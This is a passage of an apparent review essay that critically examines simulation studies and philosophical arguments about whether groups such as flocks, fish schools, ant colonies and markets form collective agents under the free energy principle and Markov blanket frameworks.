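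The mergers show only that the variables depended on each other by more than the permitted leak, not that they form collective agents. Two shoppers who reach for the last loaf of bread depend on each other in this way, and so do two people planning a meal together. Each pair could count as one agent under a strict limit on leaks and as two under a generous one. The number of agents the program reports therefore depends partly on the limit the investigator chooses.

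## Simulated groups treated as single agents

Researchers who simulate a group write the members' rules, so they know who the members are and what each one observes and prefers. They can therefore concentrate on whether the group is also an agent. Five simulation studies have looked for different signs of group agency: a boundary around the group, information that no single member carries, success at a task, and a model that describes the group as one agent.

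### A boundary drawn from shared headings

Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, simulated 100 birds, one in each cell of a square grid. Each bird heads north, south, east or west. At every step it observes its neighbours' headings, infers their overall direction, and uses expected free energy to choose its own heading. All the birds have the same generative model, which includes three rules that the computer scientist Craig Reynolds devised for animating flocks: match your neighbours' direction, avoid collisions and stay close. Matching has the largest weight, so the birds gradually align.

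To find a group blanket, Maisto and colleagues use a spectral method, which means that it relies on the eigenvectors of a matrix:

1. Over a window of several time steps, count how often each pair of birds has the same heading. Call this count A_ij for birds i and j.
2. Form the Laplacian matrix L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix of each bird's total count.
3. Find the eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue. It assigns one number y_i to each bird.
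4. Label the birds whose numbers are closest to zero as the boundary. The cut-off is typically somewhere between the 10th and 20th percentile of the absolute values.
5. Label the remaining birds with positive numbers as internal and those with negative numbers as external. A boundary bird is active if it has stronger connections to the inside and sensory if it has stronger connections to the outside.

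The eigenvector minimizes the sum of A_ij(y_i − y_j)² over all pairs, among lists of numbers y that sum to zero and have a fixed sum of squares. Birds that often share a heading therefore get similar numbers, and a bird with ties to both groups gets a number near zero.

Suppose there are five birds and two time steps. In the first step, birds 1 and 2 head north, 3 and 4 head east, and 5 heads south. In the second, bird 1 heads north, 2 and 3 head east, and 4 and 5 head south. Each bird has then shared a heading once with the next bird in the list, and the eigenvector is (0.60, 0.37, 0, −0.37, −0.60). With a cut-off at the 20th percentile, bird 3 is the boundary, birds 1 and 2 are inside, and birds 4 and 5 are outside.

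Five birds with random headings would sometimes produce this pattern. The method could nearly always assign them a boundary, because a percentile cut-off selects a fixed share of the birds. In a group of 100, it labels 10 to 20 of them as boundary, whether they are flocking or flying at random. The eigenvector's entries also sum to zero, so some birds fall on each side. Reversing all the signs gives an equally valid eigenvector, so the calculation doesn't determine which side is the flock.

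Maisto and colleagues define a Markov blanket by conditional independence, but their procedure never tests for it. The procedure doesn't measure influence either, since two birds in opposite corners count as connected if they both happen to fly north. The labels may be a reasonable way to outline a flock. To show that the outline is a Markov blanket, one would have to calculate the conditional mutual information across it and compare the result with those for other boundaries of the same size.

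### A predator among the birds

Maisto and colleagues next tested how the flock responds to danger. At step 5, when the birds' headings were still close to random, a predator appeared at a random position for one step. Another appeared at step 35, when a large flock had formed. A bird near a predator entered a "stress" state that made it flee in a random direction. The stress lasted two steps and spread to neighbouring birds. Each bird then ignored further alarms for ten steps. The researchers ran the simulation 500 times and excluded 32 runs in which the first alarm had not died down before the second predator arrived.

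They measured order by how many neighbouring birds had the same heading. After the first predator, order kept rising briefly before it fell. After the second, order started from a much higher level and fell sooner. They suggest that information may spread more efficiently through a flock that has already formed.

A simpler explanation is that, by the measure of order used, a barely aligned group has little order to lose, because two birds with random headings match a quarter of the time. Suppose that a tenth of the birds, scattered over the grid, choose new headings at random. If 90% of neighbouring pairs matched before, about 78% match afterwards. If 30% matched before, about 29% match afterwards, and the other birds' continued aligning could easily hide that loss. The formed flock would therefore appear to react faster even if the alarm travelled at the same speed both times. Average stress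 did follow much the same course after both predators, as Maisto and colleagues expected, because the rules for spreading it were the same.

### Information in pairs of birds

The main claim of the flock study is that the group carries information about the predator that individual birds lack. Maisto and colleagues tested this with partial information decomposition, which divides what two variables jointly reveal about a third into separate parts. Let I₁ and I₂ be the information that each bird's heading gives about the predator's position, and I₁₂ the information that both headings give together. Then:

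```
redundant information        = the smaller of I₁ and I₂
information unique to a bird = its own information − redundant information
synergistic information      = I₁₂ − the larger of I₁ and I₂
```

Synergy is therefore what an observer gains by looking at both birds and not just the more informative one.

They calculated these quantities for all 4,950 pairs of birds at each of 60 steps, using 1,000 runs. To keep the estimates manageable, they recorded only which quarter of the grid the predator was in. They also shuffled the predator's positions 500 times to estimate how much apparent information arises by chance.

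Averaged over all pairs, unique and redundant information stayed within the range expected by chance. Synergy exceeded that range only for the second predator, with a peak shortly after the predator appeared. The result depended on the distance between the two birds:

| Distance between birds, in cells | First predator | Second predator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | significant | significant |
| 3 | not significant | significant |
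| 5 | not significant | significant |
| 7 | not significant | not significant |

This is much better evidence than the boundary, because the analysis could have found nothing, and in several cases it did.

Synergy under this definition doesn't require the birds to interact. Suppose two witnesses who have never met each report whether a car turned left or right, and each is right 80% of the time. One report gives about 0.28 bits and both together give about 0.46, so the synergy is 0.18 bits. Independent errors like these don't explain the flock's synergy, though, because such witnesses always have at least as much redundant information as synergy, and the birds' redundancy was no greater than chance.

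A more likely explanation is that the birds fly in the same direction until a predator scatters them. The flock's direction varies from run to run, so one bird's heading alone gives no information about where the predator is. But if two birds that normally fly together have different headings, the predator was probably near them. Suppose two birds match 90% of the time when the predator is in another quarter of the grid and 25% of the time when it is in theirs. Their headings together then give about 0.28 bits of information about its location. If the birds are barely aligned and match only 35% of the time when undisturbed, the figure falls to about 0.006 bits. This would explain why synergy was higher for the second predator, and why in the early group it was significant only between immediate neighbours.

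If so, the flock carries information about the predator in the same way that a smooth sheet of ice carries information about where a stone hit it. The crack shows where the stone landed because the rest of the sheet is unbroken, but nobody would say the ice knows about the stone.

The claim that individual birds lack the information also depends on what counts as a bird's state. The analysis includes only headings and leaves out the stress state, although a bird that has just entered that state has good evidence that a predator is nearby. Birds also observe their neighbours' headings, so a single bird can compare its own heading with that of the bird next to it. The results at distances of three and five cells are therefore more interesting, because no bird has both members of such a pair among its immediate neighbours. But the analysis does not show that the flock uses the combined information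 either, since synergy is a quantity that the researchers calculated from records of many runs.

Maisto and colleagues also averaged synergy over all pairs of birds, without separating those inside the proposed blanket from those outside it, so the result cannot support the boundary. They acknowledge that no bird has a model of the flock's collective behaviour, and suggest that the flock may be such a model rather than have one.

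### Success at a shared task

Kaufmann and colleagues measured which of the members' abilities improved performance. In their simulation, two agents move around a ring of 60 cells and don't know their positions. Each has a one-bit chemical sensor that responds to food, and one agent's sensor is more reliable than the other's. Each can also see its partner's relative position and last move. Each agent tries to reach either of two targets, one shared with its partner and one of its own.

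The study varied two abilities. With "Theory of Mind", an agent infers its partner's position from the partner's movements and known desires, then uses that to work out its own. Suppose the partner wants to be at cell 10 or cell 40, has stopped moving, and is five cells behind. The agent is then probably at cell 15 or cell 45. "Goal Alignment" complements this by making both agents give less weight to their private targets. If cell 10 is the shared target, the partner has probably stopped there, so the agent can conclude that it is at cell 15.

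Kaufmann and colleagues compared agents with neither ability, with either one, and with both. They report that each step up in ability improved the system's performance, especially when what was best for the individual was also best for the group. They describe the simulations as exploratory and the results as illustrative. In their model, paying more attention to a partner does not always help, since an agent with a weak sensor can follow a partner that is confident and wrong.

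To score the whole system, they imagined many copies of the pair, each in its own world, and recorded every agent's distance from its food. The system's free energy is

F = D[q, p],

where q is the observed distribution of these distances and p is a bell curve centred on the food. It is low when most agents are near their food. Kaufmann and colleagues interpret this as inference by the system, which "expects" its members to be close to food.

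The score could have stayed the same or become worse as the agents gained abilities, so the study is a fair test of what helps them, but it is weak evidence of a collective agent. The group has this goal only because the researchers chose p. The copies never interact, and the system has no sensory or active states. A thousand moths, each circling a separate lamp, would score very well on a suitable version of this measure. The study is evidence of collective intelligence, which Kaufmann and colleagues set out to explain.

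### From members' models to a group model

A model of the group as one agent should be related to the members' own models. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, worked out this relation exactly for one kind of group. They were responding to the claim that a group of Bayesian agents necessarily makes up a larger Bayesian agent. They say this claim had received little theoretical or modelling work, even for a single example.

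Each member of the group is either "up" or "down", and it sees the states of its neighbours. It assumes that a single hidden cause, also up or down, lies behind everything it sees. If Δ is the number of neighbours that are up minus the number that are down, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the cause is up = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(ζ + γΔ))).

Here ζ is the member's prior bias towards up, and γ is how reliable it takes its neighbours to be. The member then sets its own state at random, with this probability of being up. With no bias and γ = 0.5, a member goes up with a probability of 0.73 if it sees two neighbours up and one down, and 0.95 if it sees all three up.

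This is the same rule that physicists use to simulate a spin glass, a model of magnetic materials in which many small magnets pull on each other. If the members take turns, the group as a whole visits each arrangement of ups and downs with a probability proportional to

exp(γ Σ σ_i σ_j + ζ Σ σ_i),

where σ is +1 for up and −1 for down, and the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. The members' trust in each other, γ, has become the strength of the coupling between magnets.

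The group can also be said to make inferences. If someone holds certain members fixed, the others move among the possible arrangements, each occurring with the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to it given the fixed members. For example, if three members all see each other, with γ = 0.5 and no bias, and one is fixed at up, the other two are both up 71% of the time. Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network, work this way.

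Heins and colleagues emphasise that the equivalence is fragile, and they identify several changes that break it:

- **Unequal trust.** If one member considers another more reliable than the other considers it, the pull between them is no longer symmetric and the formula for the group no longer applies.
- **A different model of neighbours.** If members assume a separate hidden cause for each neighbour, for example, their responses may no longer follow the simple rule.
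- **Acting at the same time.** If all members update at once, the group follows a different distribution. The three members in the example, with none of them fixed, are unanimous 71% of the time when they take turns and only 44% of the time when they act together.

All three changes are normal in human groups. People trust each other unequally, have different ideas about their colleagues, and often act at the same time.

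Even where the equivalence holds, Heins and colleagues state that the higher level "is not an active inference agent". It infers but doesn't act, and its inferences concern only the arrangement of its own members. They conclude that their result conflicts with the view that systems consist of active inference agents at every level. Since they work with active inference themselves, their conclusion weighs heavily against that view. This sort of inference is also not a sign of agency, since the magnetic materials that a spin glass model describes settle into their arrangements in the same way.

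### A model fitted to a group's choices

For most groups, nobody can derive the group's model from the members' models. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the group's model from its behaviour, as psychologists do with human subjects. They treat the group as one subject, record what it observes and does, and look for the settings of an active inference model that best explain the record.

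The simulated group performs a bandit task, a standard experiment in which a subject repeatedly chooses between gambling machines. The three machines give the preferred outcome with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The researchers built the group's Markov blanket by hand. A sensory agent passes each outcome to the internal agents, which number 4, 8, 16 or 100. Each internal agent then votes for a machine, and an active agent picks each machine with a probability equal to that machine's share of the vote.

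Waade and colleagues estimate a single number, the action precision α, which describes how consistently a subject chooses what it considers best. If a subject gives the three machines weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it chooses the first machine 59% of the time with α = 0.5, 80% with α = 1 and 97% with α = 2.

Before applying the method to groups, they checked whether it could recover values of α they had set. It worked well for values between 0 and 1. Above 1, the estimates became unreliable and tended towards 2 or 4 whatever the true value, because a subject that nearly always makes the same choice gives little indication of how much more consistent it could be. The value of 4 came from the estimation's prior assumptions. Without such checks, researchers could mistake an artefact of the method for a property of the group.

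They then compared groups with their members in four experiments:

| Members and voting | Estimated α of the group |
|---|---|
| Identical members, choice in proportion to votes | the same as the members' α |
| Members with different α | rises with the members' average, but more slowly |
| Choice always goes to the option with most votes | much higher than the members' average |
| Members with different preferences | much lower |

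The first result was inevitable, apart from estimation error. Choosing in proportion to the votes is the same as copying one member at random, and identical members all choose with the same probabilities.

The second follows largely from averaging. Suppose half the members have α = 0 and half have α = 2. In the example above, the first half choose the first machine 33% of the time and the second half choose it 97% of the time. The group therefore chooses it 65% of the time, as a single subject with an α of about 0.63 would, which is below the members' average of 1. Waade and colleagues mention the likely cause: raising an already high α hardly changes behaviour.

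Majority voting removes much of the randomness in members' choices, so a group can be far more consistent than any of its members. If each of 100 members votes for the best machine half the time and for each of the others a quarter of the time, the best machine gets the most votes more than 99% of the time.

The last result shows a risk in applying the method to an unfamiliar group. If half the members always want the usual prize and the other half always want the opposite outcome, the group's choices look like those of one indecisive subject, even though every member has a clear preference. The fitted model can represent this disagreement only as indecision. Waade and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a subject with no preferences behaves just like one with very low precision.

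Fitting the model to the group's choices does not test whether the group is an agent. The estimation returns a value of α for any record of choices, including one produced by a machine that copies the button press of a stranger picked at random from 100. Waade and colleagues did not compare their model with alternatives, such as one that describes the group as separate voters. The members also already know the odds, so the outcomes that the sensory agent passes on give them no reason to choose differently, and the group would behave much the same if it perceived nothing.

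The method would be more informative if researchers fitted the model to one set of circumstances and then used it to predict the group's choices in another. A model of one indecisive subject and a model of two opposed factions might fit the same record equally well but would predict different outcomes if half the members left.

### A school of fish that follows the dark

*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) comes closest to this kind of test. It builds on a model that Berdahl and colleagues published in 2013 to explain how golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water, follow moving patches of shade. Each fish in the model swims more slowly where the water is darker, stays near its neighbours and aligns with them, but cannot tell in which direction the water gets darker. The fish are not active inference agents and hold no beliefs, so any inference would belong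 to the school.

Heins constructs a generative model in which the direction and steepness of the darkness, called its gradient, produce differences in speed across the school. If two fish are separated by Δx, their difference in speed is roughly

Δv = κ θ · Δx + noise,

where θ is the gradient and κ is how strongly speed responds to darkness. κ is negative, because darkness slows the fish. Suppose κ = −2, and one fish is three units east of another and swims 1.2 units slower. Darkness then increases by about 0.2 for every unit one moves east. The pair gives no information about north and south, but a third fish to the north of them would supply it.

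The school's "belief" combines many such comparisons. Heins divides the school into four overlapping regions, estimates the gradient in each, and averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. The school's predicted heading depends on this combined estimate and on the direction the school was already moving. Heins ran 64 simulations for each of seven school sizes, from 4 fish to 256.

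In schools of 64, the estimated direction had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. In schools of 256, the average fell to 0.54, partly because a large school covers water in which the gradient points in different directions. When Heins shuffled the speeds among fish in the same region, accuracy in schools of 64 fell to almost zero. Accuracy therefore depended on which fish were swimming slowly and where.

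That control shows that the speeds contain information about the light, as they must, because each fish's speed depends directly on it. Heins, not the fish, estimated the light from those speeds, and could have done so equally well from a handful of light meters floating in a pond.

The uncertainty estimates were less accurate. In schools of 128, squared errors within regions averaged about three times what the model's variance implied. For whole schools of 64, the range of values that should have contained the true gradient 95% of the time contained it only 47% of the time. One cause was that the overlapping regions counted many fish twice. When Heins assigned each fish to one region, the figure rose only to 53%.

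The results about movement are more relevant to agency, since an agent has to act on its beliefs. Larger schools spent more time in the dark than smaller ones, and this trend was much weaker when Heins switched off alignment and attraction. The advantage disappeared when Heins compared the schools' paths with an unrelated pattern of light. The schools' success therefore depended on both the actual light and the interactions between fish.

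The predicted headings matched the school's next movement better than randomly shuffled headings did, most clearly in small schools. But shuffling also removes the tendency to keep going in the same direction, so the comparison doesn't show how much the estimated gradient contributed. A better comparison would be with a model that predicts the school will keep its current heading.

Heins also reports that the model's headings explained about 90% of the variation in how well schools of different sizes found the dark (R² ≈ 0.90). This figure is less impressive than it looks because it concerns averages for just seven school sizes, the calculation used the true gradient, and Heins chose the model from 20 candidates partly by how well it fitted these same data. Heins acknowledges that new simulations with all settings fixed would be a more independent test.

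Unlike most work on group agents, the study specifies what would count against its account, including systematic errors in direction, uncertainty that doesn't match the actual errors, and failure to predict how the school's movement responds to changes. By that standard, the overconfidence in larger schools already counts against the current version, at least as a description of how certain the school is.

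Heins also describes a stricter test that nobody has yet carried out. A researcher would first choose a physical property of the school, such as a pattern in the fish's positions and speeds, that is supposed to encode the school's belief. The researcher would then obtain the next belief in two ways, by applying Bayes' rule to the present belief and by letting the fish swim on and reading the new belief from the chosen property. If the school is performing the inference, the two results should agree. However, the estimates in the study draw on earlier observations, and Heins has not identified what in the school would store those observations.

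### Results that could have been negative

Evidence for a collective agent is worth more if the same analysis could have counted against one. The studies differ widely in this respect:

| Evidence offered | Could it have come out negative? |
|---|---|
| Blanket around the flock | Hardly, because the cut-off always labels some birds as boundary |
| Synergy about the predator | Yes, and it did for the first predator on average |
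| Better performance with more abilities | Yes, but the result concerns performance |
| Equivalence to a spin glass | Not for the original agents, which were designed for it, but it failed for modified ones |
| Precision fitted to the group | The value could vary, but every group gets one |
| Estimate of the gradient from fish speeds | Only through a poor estimator, since speed depends on light |
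| School's success at finding the dark | Yes, and it largely depended on interaction between the fish |

In the most convincing comparison, Heins switched off the social forces but left each fish's response to light unchanged. This separates what the group does because its members interact from what they would do anyway. Passengers on a railway platform would probably fail this test, because they would end up in nearly the same places even if they couldn't notice each other.

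Even so, a simple machine would pass. When two wheels joined by an axle roll from a pavement onto a lawn at an angle, the wheel that reaches the grass first slows down, and the axle turns towards the grass. The difference in speed between the wheels indicates where the rougher ground is and predicts which way the axle will turn. Without the axle, each wheel would roll on without turning. Like the school, the pair of wheels responds to its surroundings in a way that depends on the connection between its parts, but it has no preference for grass.

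## What could separate agents from other things with blankets

The two wheels on an axle have a blanket, but they are not an agent. A test for agents that uses blankets therefore needs a further condition, and several writers have proposed one. Others doubt that blankets are a sound starting point, because a blanket may be a feature of a scientist's model and not of the thing the model describes.

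### Boundaries on a map

Bruineberg and colleagues think that writers on the free energy principle use the term "Markov blanket" for two different things. A Pearl blanket, their name for the original sense, is a set of variables in someone's model. A Friston blanket would be part of the world, the physical boundary at which an organism senses and acts. They compare the two to features on a map, where a river stands for a river in the landscape but contour lines don't stand for lines on the ground. In their view, much of the literature treats blankets like rivers when they are more like contour lines. *Multiscale integration*, for example, claims to be "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries".

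Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee, neurons in the spinal cord respond, and the leg kicks. The patient can also move the leg on purpose, and someone else can knock it:

```
doctor's intention  → hammer blow
patient's intention → motor command
hammer blow    → spinal neurons ← motor command
spinal neurons → leg movement   ← knock from someone else
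```

Suppose we count the motor command as internal to the patient. Pearl's rule then puts the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer blow in the command's blanket. The hammer blow is included because, like the power surge in the burglar alarm example, it is another possible cause of the same effect, in this case the firing of the spinal neurons. But the hammer belongs to the doctor, and it would be strange to call it part of the patient's boundary.

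Starting from the spinal neurons doesn't help. Their blanket contains the leg movement, which could count as an active state of the patient, but it also contains the knock from someone else, which has the same formal position in the graph. We could leave variables like the knock out of the blanket, but then the blanket would no longer make the inside and outside independent, which was the reason for using it.

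In a more detailed model, the hammer stretches a muscle, and the stretch sets off the signal to the spinal neurons. If we add the stretch to the graph, it replaces the hammer in the blanket. The muscle, unlike the hammer, belongs to the patient, but we can keep adding steps. Bruineberg and colleagues cite Michael Anderson's argument that some cause is always closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. Each added step moves the boundary further inward, although the patient hasn't changed.

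How much detail a model should include depends on the data and the question. A brain scan that averages over thousands of neurons cannot support a model of individual neurons. In Friston's simulated soup, the blanket came from a table of electrochemical influences, which left out the mechanical forces between the same particles. A table that included those forces might have given a different blanket. Scientists usually prefer the simplest model that fits their measurements, but the boundaries in that model need not match the boundaries of real objects.

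So a blanket in a model is evidence of a boundary in the world only if we have a good reason to trust that particular model to show boundaries. Bruineberg and colleagues suspect that this reason would then do most of the work. They consider three ways to take the claim about boundaries:

- **Literal.** The world itself is a network of variables. This is a substantial metaphysical thesis, and the mathematics doesn't establish it.
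- **Realist.** Blankets represent real boundaries. This requires a principled way to choose the right model.
- **Instrumental.** Blankets are useful for modelling. This is safe, but it doesn't settle where an organism ends.

Some realists propose to count only the blankets around systems that minimise free energy. But we can describe very many systems this way. Bruineberg and colleagues mention the Earth's climate and the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed.

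### One notion or two

A defender of the free energy principle can reply that there is only one notion of a Markov blanket, because conditional independence is the same property whether the variables describe a burglar alarm or a cell. On this view, all blankets belong to models, and researchers test these models as they would any others. A boundary around a cell is then a hypothesis, which they accept or reject based on the predictions of the model that contains it.

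Bruineberg and colleagues point out in the target article that Pearl's blankets concern a fixed set of random variables in a graph without loops. The free energy principle needs further assumptions, such as a steady state, to apply blankets to processes that change over time and contain loops. Those assumptions may be true of a given system, but the success of Pearl's blankets in statistics is not evidence that they are.

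Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but object to the sharp division. A researcher can start with a model that is just convenient and gradually add detail, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. The result is still a model, but it describes the mechanism more and more specifically, and the blanket marks which part of it concerns the boundary.

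This seems right as a description of good science, and it gives blankets a modest use. But it doesn't make them a distinguishing feature of agents. The cell and the wheels on their axle both have blankets, and the cell differs from the wheels because it produces its membrane.

Another commentary, *There is no "inference within a model"*, is more pessimistic than the target article. It argues that no instrumental version of the search for real boundaries is viable, and that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether a mind extends beyond the body.

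### An agent that moves

Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, raised a different objection, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose an ant comes to a fork in a tunnel and goes left if it smells sugar there and right if it doesn't. A purely physical model might have one variable for the contents of each small region of space at each moment. It is then hard to say which of these variables are inside the ant's blanket at noon, because that depends on which way the ant went.

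A blanket that encloses only the left tunnel misses the ant whenever the ant goes right, and one that encloses both tunnels always includes an empty one. Observing where the ant went doesn't help, because a blanket depends on the probabilities in the model before anyone learns the values of the variables. The objection applies to anything whose path depends on what it senses, which includes nearly everything we would want to call an agent.

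We could instead build a model with a variable for "the ant at noon", wherever the ant is. Then the blanket is easy to draw, but we have already singled out the ant in defining the variable, so we don't need a blanket to find it.

A commenter answered that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can also consist of quantities that we calculate from the model's original variables, such as the temperature of the ant's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski agreed that he had made an unnecessary assumption and marked the post as no longer endorsed. But he pointed out that we may then lose the distinction between sensing and acting. The physical model's causal graph lets us say what counts as an input or an output, and a quantity that moves with the ant has no simple place in that graph. Another commenter suggested building a second, coarser causal model in which every change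 to a variable corresponds to some underlying physical change. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* records that Demski had earlier accused active inference of the same mistake, and that three other researchers disagreed with his criticism.

The correction lets blankets describe moving agents, but it helps less with finding them, because whoever defines "the temperature of the ant's surface" must already be able to tell the ant from the tunnel. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm partly avoids this problem by learning from data which elements to label as the object at each moment. The problem is more serious for a group. A colony's foragers scatter over a wide area and mix with ants from other nests, so a boundary that follows the colony has to follow each member, and whoever defines it must know which ants are members.

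### Changing the coupling and looking ahead

Four cases help compare the conditions that people have proposed in addition to a blanket: two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam and fall into step, a thermostat that turns on a boiler when a room is colder than 20 °C, an ant colony that feeds and defends itself, and a market that sets the price of wheat. A useful condition should exclude the clocks. Most people would also exclude the thermostat, and many would include the colony, but the market is disputed.

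Kirchhoff and colleagues distinguish "mere" from "adaptive" active inference, and use the clocks as their example of mere active inference. Each clock responds to the other through the beam, so an observer can describe it as inferring what the other is doing. But neither clock can alter how the beam connects them. A system performs adaptive active inference if it changes its relation to its surroundings in ways that help it keep going.

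The thermostat acts on the room, but it always responds to a given temperature in the same way, so it fails too. A colony passes fairly easily, because it can send out more foragers when many return with food and can move to a new nest. The market is harder to judge. A high price draws in new farmers, which changes the market's connection to the world, but the condition also requires that the change help the market. The definition doesn't specify what is good for a wheat market, as opposed to what is good for farmers or bakers.

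Kirchhoff and colleagues connect adaptive inference with a model that has "temporal depth", meaning that it covers the results of actions the system hasn't yet taken. The person in the dark hallway had such a model, but someone who turned the key from habit wouldn't compare any actions.

This condition is clear for an agent whose model we can inspect, but behaviour alone can be misleading. Many older thermostats contain a small resistor that warms the sensor while the boiler is running, so the boiler switches off early and the room doesn't overshoot 20 °C. The early switch-off comes from the resistor an engineer put there, though the thermostat behaves as if it expected the radiators to keep giving off heat.

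Evolution can produce the same appearance in ants. Colonies of some species store seeds before winter, but perhaps each ant just collects more seeds when the days get shorter. Seth and colleagues distinguish between being a model, as the Watt governor is from an observer's point of view, and having one. They sensibly propose that the claim that a system has a model is justified if it leads to testable predictions we would not otherwise have made.

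For example, researchers could release a harmless scent an hour before they block the tunnel to a colony's food. If the colony learned to bring in extra food when it smelled the scent, that particular response could not have evolved beforehand. The researchers would still have to rule out that individual ants had each learned it separately. Without such experiments, they can't tell whether the colony meets the condition.

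Temporal depth requires a system to compare its own possible actions, so forecasting events such as a drought is not enough. Wheat traders meet this condition because each compares buying with selling. There is no sign that the wheat market meets it. The price of wheat rises when forecasters expect a drought, but nothing in the market compares different prices as actions the market could take.

### Particles that infer their own actions

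Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, sort things with blankets into classes. They use the word "particle" for anything with a blanket, whatever its size, and draw three distinctions:

- Random fluctuations disturb the movement of dissipative particles, but not that of conservative ones.
- Active particles have active states, and inert ones don't.
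- In "strange" particles, active states have no direct influence on internal states. In ordinary ones they do.

Strange particles are the candidates for agents. A strange particle's actions can affect its internal states only through its senses. So if we read the internal states as beliefs about the causes of what the particle senses, those beliefs must cover its own actions as well as the outside world. Friston and colleagues say that this gives such particles an apparent autonomy.

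We can often check this condition, because it concerns what influences what, but it gives some odd results. For example, an electronic thermostat might store the latest temperature reading and set a switch accordingly. The switch affects the stored reading only through the boiler, the room and the sensor, so the thermostat has the structure of a strange particle. If we add a wire that sends the switch's position back to the thermostat, the switch influences the internal states directly, and the thermostat becomes an ordinary particle. By this condition, the wire moves the thermostat further from being an agent, even though it gives the thermostat better information about its own actions.

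The clocks count as ordinary, as they should, because the beam pushes back on whatever pushes it. The market also fails if we treat the price as its action on farmers and bakers, since the traders inside it see the price directly. We can't classify the colony until someone has assigned the active and sensory labels. A forager carries out the colony's actions on the way out and brings back information on the way home, so the same ant seems to be both.

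A strange particle would have to infer its actions to know about them, but this doesn't show that it does infer them. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) states a more demanding requirement. To work out the consequences of its actions, an agent must represent its own boundary and its relation to the world, as well as the causes in the world. Someone in a rowing boat, for instance, needs to know whether the boat is rocking because of a wave or because they have just stood up. A thermostat with no record of its switch can't tell whether the boiler or the afternoon sun warmed the room, because it would register the same rise in temperature either way.

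### Systems that make their own parts

A different tradition looks at how a system is made. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have a description in terms of a probabilistic steady state. They cite Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) for the point that such descriptions can't identify which systems produce their own boundaries. On this view, the important property is organisational closure, which a system has if its processes depend on certain structures, such as enzymes and membranes, and keep rebuilding them as they decay.

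López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four properties that people often run together:

| Property | What a system with it does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | rebuilds the structures it depends on, while matter passes through it |
| Goal-directedness | maintains itself in ways that favour its own survival |
| Agency | changes its dealings with its environment in light of possible futures, through an organisation of its own |
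| Open-endedness | remakes its ways of sensing and acting, and the standards for its own future survival |

They don't present these as successive levels, and they stress that a system can be autonomous or goal-directed without being an agent. Markov blankets have a minor role in their theory, as tools that researchers may use once they understand how the system is organised.

The clocks and the thermostat lack closure, since neither makes or repairs its own parts. People also set the thermostat's target. If someone turned the dial to 5 °C, it would keep the room at that temperature, and the cold would do it no harm. Workers in an ant colony raise the larvae that will replace them and repair the nest, so the colony is a strong candidate for autonomy. Whether it is also an agent depends on evidence about foresight, which, as noted above, is missing.

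A market again falls in between. Trade depends on contracts, weights and measures, and some trust between strangers. Trading helps to sustain these conditions where traders maintain them by shunning cheats, but the market relies on others where courts and inspectors do this work. Whether a market sustains itself therefore depends on which structures the investigator considers essential, because the theory doesn't specify them.

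Of the proposals, only closure directly explains why what happens to a system should matter to it. But like the requirement of a collective steady state, it excludes juries. A jury depends on a court to select its members, give it a question and provide the room, and it rebuilds none of these. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat the source of a system's purposes as one sign among several, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

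Most of the verdicts in the following table are inferences from the definitions, not statements by the people who proposed them:

| Condition | Two clocks | Thermostat | Ant colony | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive active inference | No | No | Yes | No verdict, because it is unclear what is good for a market |
| Model of its own future actions | No | No | No verdict without experiments | True of the traders, no sign of it in the market |
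| "Strange" particle | No | Yes, unless it can check its own switch | No verdict until someone assigns the labels | No, if the price is its action |
| Autonomy through closure | No | No | Yes | No verdict until someone lists the essential structures |
| Agency according to López-Díaz and Gershenson | No | No | No verdict without evidence of foresight | No verdict |

All the conditions exclude the clocks, so each improves on a bare blanket. The market doesn't clearly meet any of them, most often because the investigator has to make a choice first. The colony meets two of them because of things biologists can observe without looking for a blanket, such as how it sends out foragers and raises its young.

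### A car park counter with beliefs

Two of these conditions, adaptive inference and temporal depth, depend on what a system's model contains. If nobody designed the system, an observer has to attribute a model to it, and this may be too easy. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) works out when such an interpretation is consistent.

They start with a machine that has internal states and receives inputs. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, possibly with some randomness. An interpretation adds a model of a hidden cause that produces the inputs, and assigns a belief about this cause to every state of the machine. Take the simple case in which the hidden cause h stays the same. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine can move from state y to state y′ on receiving input s,

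belief(h and s | y) = belief(s | y) × belief(h | y′).

The belief assigned to the new state must be the old belief updated on the input by Bayes' rule.

One of their examples is a machine that stores the difference between the counts of two kinds of input. The counter at the entrance to a car park works like this, adding one when a car enters and subtracting one when a car leaves. We can interpret it as inferring which of two coins someone is tossing, where one lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Each arriving car counts as heads and each departing car as tails. At zero, the counter's belief in the first coin is 0.5. At +1 it is 0.8, and at +2 it is about 0.94. For the first step, both sides of the equation are 0.5 × 0.8, and the equation holds for all the other steps too.

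It also holds if the coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, in which case +2 stands for a belief of about 0.69. The same is true for any pair of coins with opposite biases and any starting belief. The counter therefore has infinitely many consistent readings, and observing it more closely can't help us choose between them, since they all fit the same behaviour.

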